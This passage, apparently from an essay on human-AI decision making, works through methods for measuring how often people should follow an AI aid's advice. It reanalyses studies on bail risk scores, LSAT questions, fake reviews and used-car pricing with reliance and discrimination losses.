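Suppose the running example used the concurrent protocol, so that the record contained no first answers. It would show that the user was right on 68 of the 80 trials with right advice and 7 of the 20 with wrong advice. If trials without advice have already shown that the user is right 70% of the time alone, the probability of this record for any value of s, called its likelihood, is proportional to

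(0.7 + 0.3s)⁶⁸ × (0.3(1 − s))¹² × (0.7(1 − s))⁷ × (0.3 + 0.7s)¹³

The four terms stand for right and wrong answers after right advice, then right and wrong answers after wrong advice. The expression is largest when s is 0.5, the same switch rate observed directly in the sequential record. Losing the first answers raises the standard error from 8 points to about 10. The full model also allows for differences in people's ability, in the difficulty of the images, and in the probability of adopting advice.

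To validate the model, Tejeda and colleagues ran one experiment with concurrent advice and another with sequential advice, where they could see people's switches directly. Both used the noisy photographs described in the previous section. The patterns of reliance the model inferred closely tracked those people showed in the experiments. This is good evidence that the model can recover reliance in this task. I am less certain that it could do so in a task like the radiologists', where asking for a first answer seems to have changed how people used the advice.

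The model assumes that people never abandon an answer that the advice confirms and never respond to advice by choosing a third option. It also assumes that they are as skilled when advice is shown as when it isn't, which may be the weakest assumption. Suppose the user in the running example concentrates less when help is available, so that their own answers would be right only 60% of the time, but still switches on half of disagreements. They would then be right on 80% of trials with right advice and 30% of trials with wrong advice. An analyst who assumes 70% skill would infer a switch rate of 33% from the 80% figure and 57% from the 30% figure.

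Such a gap is a useful warning that something is wrong with the model. Its absence is weaker evidence that the model is sound, because users who can tell good advice from bad switch more often to right advice, which creates an opposite gap that could cancel out the first.

The final answers also can't show whether the user formed an opinion at all. Suppose a user copies the aid on half of all trials without looking at the case, and answers the rest alone. This user is right on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85% of trials when the aid is right, and on 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% when it is wrong. A user who considers every case and switches on half of disagreements would have exactly the same figures. *When not to help* (2025) bases its model on the first account, in which a person either adheres to the advice or ignores it and decides alone. An employer would want to know which account is true, since the user who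 copies neglects half of the cases. Response times might help to distinguish the two.

*When not to help* also assumes that the advice is always right. That leaves only the first of the two equations, so an analyst could not use wrong advice to check the estimate.

Other researchers do not assume that everyone responds to advice in the same way. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) first models how people decide alone, then treats each form of assistance as a change to that process. *Mix and Match* divides people into several types with different patterns of reliance and infers the types from their advised decisions. Separating types is useful because an average switching probability, like a mean weight of advice, can hide a mixture of strategies. Steyvers and Kumar, who also worked on the 2022 model, argue for such methods because people's behaviour does not directly reveal their strategies and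 beliefs about an AI.

### Acceptance logs and randomised advice

Organisations that use decision aids often keep an acceptance log, which records each recommendation and whether the user followed it. The bail trial in Dane County shows how misleading such a log could be. Imai, Greiner and their colleagues arranged for court staff to calculate the risk score in every case, but to give it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors could not manipulate them, so the two sets of cases should have differed only by chance.

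If the court had used the score in every case, its log would have resembled the "shown" column below. The figures come from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision matched, hidden | Judge's decision matched, shown | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% | 23% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% | 15% |
| All cases | 69.9% | 75.5% | 19% |

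The log would record the judge as accepting three quarters of the recommendations. But if the recommendation never moved any decisions away from its advice, the randomised comparison implies that it changed the decision in only about one in thirteen of those acceptances. Without that assumption, the recommendation could have moved from 5.6% to 30% of all decisions toward its advice.

The trial results are too imprecise to show which kind of recommendation influenced the judge more, although the log would also suggest that the judge relied on the score much more when it recommended release. Matches increased by 8.3 points for cash bail and 3.4 points for release, with margins of error of about 7 and 4 points, but the share of disagreements that became matches was larger for release.

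Imai and colleagues concluded from the same trial that providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. They measured whether decisions became harsher or more lenient on average, and the judge chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the score and 705 of 948 with it. The rise in agreement shows that the score probably still influenced some decisions. With the score, the judge released more of the people whom it recommended releasing and imposed cash bail on more of the others. These changes roughly cancelled out, so comparing only the overall bail rates would not reveal them.

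*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, concludes that these tools have so far changed pretrial and sentencing rulings only modestly, if at all. In the Dane County trial, the extra agreement did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate.

The trial may understate the score's influence on judges. Judges who regularly see the score may learn what it tends to recommend and apply this to cases where they don't see it, so those cases would no longer show unaided judgment. Imai and colleagues assumed that one case did not affect another, and they analysed only each person's first arrest in the study period to make this more plausible, but a judge could still learn general patterns. The data are also interim. R-universe's *Replication Codes for Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* includes the researchers' warning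 that they used half of the observations to illustrate methods, not to draw substantive conclusions.

An organisation can measure reliance this way while withholding advice from fewer than half of its cases, but the estimate will be less precise. If the court had hidden the score in only 10% of the same 1,891 cases, the standard error on the 5.6-point difference would have risen from about 2.0 points to 3.5, too large to distinguish the effect from zero.

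Some organisations cannot withhold advice at random, perhaps because they believe the advice prevents serious mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention studies that instead compared cases on either side of an algorithm's threshold, or used the gradual introduction of an algorithm. These comparisons can estimate unaided decisions better than an acceptance log does, but a threshold comparison applies only to cases near the threshold. In a gradual introduction, a court may change its bail policy when it adopts a risk score, and its decisions could then move toward the recommendations even if no judge reads them.

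## How often users should switch

The user in the running example gets 75 of 100 answers right. The user would have got 70 right alone and 80 by copying every recommendation, which suggests that the user relied on the aid too little. But the user also followed 65% of the aid's wrong recommendations, which many researchers would call overreliance.

Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find the same contradiction in published studies. They trace it to the usual standard for appropriate reliance, following advice if and only if it is right. People deciding whether to follow advice can only judge how likely it is to be right, and the choice that is more likely to be right sometimes turns out wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) likewise argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must account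 for the limited information people have when they decide.

### The rational decision-maker's switch rate

Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the aid's answer when it differs from their own, which is the switch rate expressed as a probability. They then imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the advice, and who knows how likely each answer is to be right in the circumstances. This decision-maker picks the answer with the higher expected payoff, measured in whatever the task awards, such as points or money. The appropriate level of reliance is the rate at which the rational decision-maker would pick the advice. People over-rely if they switch more often than this and under-rely if they switch less often.

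Suppose the user in the running example also rates each first answer as high or low confidence, and each correct final answer earns one point. The 38 disagreements divide as follows.

| Confidence in first answer | Disagreements | Aid right | User right | User switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| High | 14 | 4 | 10 | 7 |

The user switches on half of the disagreements at each confidence level, and so makes no use of the difference in confidence. A rational decision-maker would follow the aid on all 24 low-confidence disagreements and keep the first answer on all 14 high-confidence ones. This would give 20 right answers in the first group and 10 in the second, plus the 56 cases where the user and the aid were both right from the start, for a score of 86. The appropriate switch rate is 24 of 38, or 63%. At 50%, the user switches too rarely, even though they followed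 65% of the wrong advice.

The rational decision-maker's final answer also matches 10 of the aid's 20 wrong recommendations. Four of these come from the 24 low-confidence disagreements, where the user switches to the aid's answer. In the other 6, the user and the aid make the same mistake, so no disagreement alerts the user to it. A conventional count would put overreliance at 50%, even though the user did as well as the available information allowed.

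The appropriate switch rate here equals the share of disagreements on which the aid is right, but only by coincidence. Without the confidence ratings, the aid would still be right on 63% of disagreements, but the rational decision-maker would switch on all of them, because each switch would be more likely to help than to harm.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

A user can fall short of 86 by switching at the wrong rate, on the wrong trials, or both. Guo and colleagues use four scores to separate these two causes.

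| Score | What it measures | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always following the aid or always keeping the first answer, whichever is better | 80 |
| Benchmark | The rational decision-maker's choices | 86 |
| Benchmark at the user's rate | The best choices by someone who must switch as often as the user | 82.7 |
| Observed performance | The user's actual choices | 75 |

The third score is for a rational decision-maker who may switch only 19 times. They would use all 19 switches on low-confidence disagreements, and on average 19 × 20/24 = 15.8 of those switches would lead to a right answer. Of the answers they kept, the five remaining low-confidence ones would include 0.8 right answers on average, and the high-confidence ones would include 10. Adding the 56 shared right answers gives a score of 82.7.

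The losses are the gaps between these scores:

reliance loss = benchmark − benchmark at the user's rate = 86 − 82.7 = 3.3 points

discrimination loss = benchmark at the user's rate − observed performance = 82.7 − 75 = 7.7 points

Reliance loss is the performance a user loses by switching too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is what the user loses by switching on the wrong disagreements. More than two thirds of this user's shortfall is discrimination loss, because the user gives up confident answers and keeps doubtful ones.

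Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 6 points here. This gap is the most that combining the two parties' judgments could add to the better party's score. On that scale, the reliance loss is 0.56 and the discrimination loss is 1.28. Their sum exceeds 1 because the user scored below the baseline.

Losses are measured in payoff because the distance between two switch rates does not show how much a mistake matters. If the user and the aid were both guessing, for instance, every switch rate would give the same expected score, so neither a user who switched on 10% of disagreements nor one who switched on 90% would lose any expected payoff.

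The reliance loss is not a measure of what the user would gain by correcting the switch rate, as the next table shows. In the table, "best choices" are those of a rational decision-maker limited to a given number of switches, and "random choices" are those of a user who ignores confidence.

| Switches | Switch rate | Score with best choices | Score with random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 70 |
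| 10 | 26% | 76.7 | 72.6 |
| 19 | 50% | 82.7 | 75 |
| 24 | 63% | 86 | 76.3 |
| 30 | 79% | 83.4 | 77.9 |
| 38 | 100% | 80 | 80 |

If the user moved from 50% to the appropriate rate of 63% but still ignored confidence, the score would rise by 1.3 points. Only a user who already chooses the right trials to switch on would gain the full 3.3. A user who can't learn to do that would score higher by switching every time, reaching 80, although Guo and colleagues would define this as over-reliance. They acknowledge a related difficulty, that in practice any attempt to reduce one loss will probably change the other.

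### Fake reviews, law-school questions and rearrests

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In the first, Lai and Tan studied fake hotel reviews and treated agreement as a measure of trust. They did not record participants' first answers, so Guo and colleagues used the distribution of human answers to each review instead.

The aid alone outscored the people it advised in every condition. It also outscored the benchmark at their own reliance rate, so people followed the aid too rarely to match it, even with the best choice of when to reject its advice. The full benchmark was only slightly above the aid's score, because people who barely beat chance could add little to such an accurate model. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together.

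Reliance loss was similar whether the model's prediction came with the accuracy statement or with shaded words, but discrimination loss was smaller with the statement. Guo and colleagues suggest that the statement helped people judge when the model was more likely to be right than they were. How it did so is unclear, since the stated accuracy was the same for every review and could not by itself show which predictions were wrong. Perhaps people who knew the model was usually right disagreed with it only on the reviews they felt surest about.

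The second experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal and colleagues (2021), used an aid about as accurate as its users, which left them more room to improve on it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the part in which people answered four-option questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Some participants saw only the aid's answer. Others also saw explanations for its top answer, its top two answers, or either one or two answers depending on the question.

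Bansal and colleagues found that people with the aid beat both the aid alone and people alone, but that explanations made no clear difference to overall scores. Explanations improved performance when the aid was right and worsened it when the aid was wrong, so the researchers suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis supports part of this account, because people in every condition followed the aid more often than the rational decision-maker would have. But the reliance loss, which comes from following the aid too often, was very small. Most of the gap between people's scores and the benchmark was discrimination loss, which comes from following the aid on the wrong questions.

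Warning users to trust the aid less would address the smaller loss. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people recognise which questions the aid is likely to get wrong.

The method may partly explain why the loss from over-reliance was so small. A rational decision-maker who has to switch slightly too often will make the extra switches where the person and the aid are about equally likely to be right. With four options, the person and the aid can also give different wrong answers, and switching between those doesn't change the score. In the four-option version of the running example, a decision-maker who knew every answer could switch on 24 to 28 of the 42 disagreements without losing a point. The real participants may have chosen their extra switches much less well, but the method counts that as poor discrimination, not over-reliance.

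In the third experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the advice from the start (the concurrent protocol), and others answered before seeing it (the sequential protocol). The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right rate of reliance without helping them tell which advice to follow.

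Participants in that experiment gave both a yes-or-no prediction and a probability of rearrest. Guo and colleagues scored both with the same formula, one minus the squared error, and concluded that people were better at giving probabilities. The formula accounts for some of that difference. Answering "50%" every time earns 0.75 per case, while tossing a coin for a yes-or-no answer earns 0.5 on average. A cautious probability is a legitimate answer, but the higher score does not necessarily mean people understood the cases better.

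### What the benchmark requires

Researchers can't calculate an appropriate switch rate without a payoff rule, and the rate can change with the rule. Suppose the running example consists of medical scans, and in all 38 disagreements the user says "normal" and the aid says "abnormal". If missing an abnormal scan is three times as bad as a false alarm, keeping the 14 high-confidence answers would result in 4 misses, which are as bad as 12 false alarms. Switching them would result in only 10 false alarms. A rational decision-maker would therefore switch on every disagreement, so the appropriate rate would rise from 63% to 100% even though the user and the aid would be as accurate as before.

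Participants also have to know enough about the task to find the best policy. The rational decision-maker in the running example knows that the aid is right on 20 of the 24 low-confidence disagreements. Participants who receive no feedback can't learn this, so a large discrimination loss may reflect what the experimenters didn't tell them. Hullman's blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) introduces a paper she wrote with Alex Kale and Jason Hartline. They argue that researchers can blame a loss on human bias only if the experiment gave participants what they needed to identify the best decision.

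Some critics object more broadly that people do not reason like the rational decision-maker. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) replies that decision theory describes how to choose consistently under uncertainty, not how people choose, and that its prescriptions are useful as a point of comparison. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't settle how much the rational decision-maker should know, which heavily affects the result, as the running example shows.

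| What the rational decision-maker knows | Appropriate rate | Benchmark | Benchmark at 50% | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only overall accuracy on disagreements | 100% | 80 | 75 | 5 | 0 |
| The user's confidence | 63% | 86 | 82.7 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| The right answer to every trial | 63% | 94 | 89 | 5 | 14 |

The same 75 right answers can come with a discrimination loss of zero or 14 points. In the first row, the benchmark also equals the baseline, so the gap between the two is zero and the losses can't be divided by it. When the gap is small, as with the fake reviews, dividing by it turns modest losses into very large numbers.

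An analysis can accidentally give the rational decision-maker the answers. If every case in an experiment is different, the data contain no repeated examples from which to estimate how likely the aid is to be right on a case of that kind. A decision-maker who treats the data as the whole truth then looks up who was right on each trial, so the benchmark becomes the share of trials on which either the user or the aid was right. This is *overfitting*, because the apparent skill would vanish on new cases.

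Guo and colleagues recognise the problem and calculate two versions of the benchmark. The overfitted version is an upper bound. For the lower bound, they sort similar cases into a small number of groups and tell the rational decision-maker only which group a case belongs to. They choose the number of groups by testing the resulting policy on data not used to form the groups. Their main results use the upper bound, but they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions for all three experiments, so overfitting alone is unlikely to explain the large discrimination loss on the LSAT questions.

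Coarse groups have the opposite weakness, because they may leave out information that people used. The discerning user switched on 19 disagreements and finished with 85 right answers, more than the 82.7 possible at that switch rate using confidence alone. This user must have noticed something else, such as a blurred image or an implausible recommendation. An analyst who recorded only confidence would calculate a discrimination loss of minus 2.3 points.

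The framework requires people's first answers, or estimates of them, and it also requires people to form their own judgment before consulting the advice. If they copy the aid without looking at the case, the two losses no longer describe how they made their decisions. The rational decision-maker used as the benchmark can choose only between the person's answer and the aid's, even when a third answer is correct. Guo and colleagues note that this restriction makes their definition unsuitable for numerical estimates, where people often choose a number between their own and the aid's.

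### How overrides determine accuracy

Schoeffer and colleagues take a different approach that works without first answers, dividing final answers into *adherence* (matches with the advice) and *overrides*. An override is correct if the advice was wrong, and wrong if the advice was right. For a two-option task, with everything as a share of all trials,

adherence + overrides = 100%

aid's accuracy = correct adherence + wrong overrides

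final accuracy = correct adherence + correct overrides

The second line holds because people either follow or override each right recommendation. Subtracting it from the third gives

final accuracy = aid's accuracy − wrong overrides + correct overrides

The user in the running example overrides 12 correct recommendations and 7 wrong ones, so final accuracy is 80 − 12 + 7 = 75%. People can do better than the aid only if more than half of their overrides are correct. They must also follow it often enough. If an aid is right 90% of the time, anyone who follows less than 80% of its advice will do worse than the aid.

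These equations are useful for rereading published experiments, because three commonly reported figures determine all the others:

correct adherence = (adherence + aid's accuracy + final accuracy − 100%) / 2

In the running example, correct adherence is (81 + 80 + 75 − 100) / 2 = 68%. Subtracting 68% from each of the three rates gives 13% wrong adherence, 12% wrong overrides and 7% correct overrides.

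The equations describe results well but are less useful for deciding how often people should follow advice. Schoeffer and colleagues call it over-reliance when adherence exceeds the aid's accuracy, because perfect decisions require the two to be equal. By that standard, the user in the running example over-relies slightly, with 81% adherence to an aid that is 80% accurate. The rational decision-maker has even higher adherence, at 86%, and also scores higher. The six shared mistakes count as adherence, and no policy based on disagreements can remove them.

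Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a measure of the quality of reliance, Q. It runs from 0, for the lowest final accuracy possible at a given level of adherence, to 1, for the highest. The user in the running example has a Q of 0.37, the rational decision-maker has 0.71, and a user who never looked at the advice has 0.70. Because the formula doesn't include the user's first answer, people get a higher Q for skill that has nothing to do with how they handle advice.

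Q is also hard to compare between experiments because it can depend on the aid's accuracy, although Schoeffer and colleagues describe it as independent. If adherence is at least as high as the aid's accuracy, people who override at random have an expected Q equal to the aid's error rate, which is 0.20 for an aid that is right 80% of the time and 0.40 for one that is right 60% of the time. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, which Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, participants followed about 87% of the advice from an aid that was 67% accurate. Q was 0.29 with one kind of explanation and 0.22 with another. Both values are below the 0.33 expected from random overrides, so these participants showed no sign of knowing when to overrule the aid.

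### Higher accuracy without better judgment

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of why these components matter. In the study, 240 people each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Each listing included photographs and technical details, and GPT-5.1's answer was already on the screen when participants judged the price. The researchers chose the cars so that the model was right on 75% of them.

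Participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. Copying the AI on every trial would have given them 75% accuracy. Their final accuracy was 75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9%, about 11 points lower.

The experiment compared four versions of the advice. The simplest contained only the AI's overall answer. The others added separate answers based on the photographs and on the technical details, a written explanation, or both. The last column below shows the expected accuracy of people who follow the same amount of advice but choose at random which advice to override.

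| What participants saw | Adherence | Correct overrides | Final accuracy | Accuracy with random overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall answer | 64.9% | 10.9% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| With separate answers | 70.0% | 9.1% | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| With an explanation | 68.9% | 10.0% | 63.9% | 59.5% |
| With both | 74.1% | 8.9% | 66.9% | 62.1% |

Mishra and colleagues use final accuracy as their main measure of appropriate reliance, and by that measure the fullest display did best, 5.1 points ahead of the simplest. Yet people who saw the fullest display overrode only 35% of the AI's wrong recommendations, compared with 44% for people who saw only the overall answer. They still scored higher because they followed 77% of its right recommendations, compared with 68%, and the AI gave three right recommendations for every wrong one.

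Schoeffer and colleagues give the general rule. If people can't tell right advice from wrong, then

final accuracy = (1 − aid's accuracy) + (2 × aid's accuracy − 1) × adherence

If an aid is right 75% of the time, following another 10% of its recommendations turns 7.5% of trials from wrong to right and 2.5% from right to wrong, a net gain of 5 points. Adherence was 9.2 points higher with the fullest display than with the simplest. That increase alone would raise accuracy by 4.6 points, nearly all of the 5.1-point gain, without any improvement in judgment.

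When the AI's separate answers for a car agreed, displaying them led people to follow right advice more often (80% of the time, up from 71%) but to override wrong advice less often (25%, down from 37.5%). When the answers conflicted, displaying them changed almost nothing. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right on 75% of cars whether its answers agreed or not. Both answers also came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. Outside the laboratory, agreement might be a useful sign that the advice is right, which would make it more sensible to treat it as confirmation.

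The effect of written explanations is less clear. People who saw them followed more of the right advice (75% compared with 70%) and overrode slightly less of the wrong advice (38% compared with 40%), though the second difference is well within chance. The researchers found no reliable sign that explanations affected responses to right and wrong advice differently, so the result is weak evidence that explanations improved judgment.

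More adherence would have lowered accuracy if the participants had been better than the AI at judging prices. Suppose a car dealer is right 90% of the time and makes errors independently of this AI. The dealer and the AI disagree on 30% of cars, and the dealer is right on three quarters of those. If the dealer switches to the AI's answer on a random half of the disagreements, the dealer's accuracy falls from 90% to 82.5%.

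Mishra and colleagues did not record first answers, but the simple model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the switch rate. The estimate assumes that participants' accuracy without advice would have been the same whether the AI was right or wrong, and that they switched equally often in both cases. The switch rate is the difference between accuracy on right advice and accuracy on wrong advice. It is 24% with the simplest display and 42% with the fullest, while estimated accuracy without advice hardly changes, at 58% and 61%. At those levels of accuracy, the AI would be right in about two thirds of disagreements, so participants who could not tell when it was right should have switched every time they disagreed with it.
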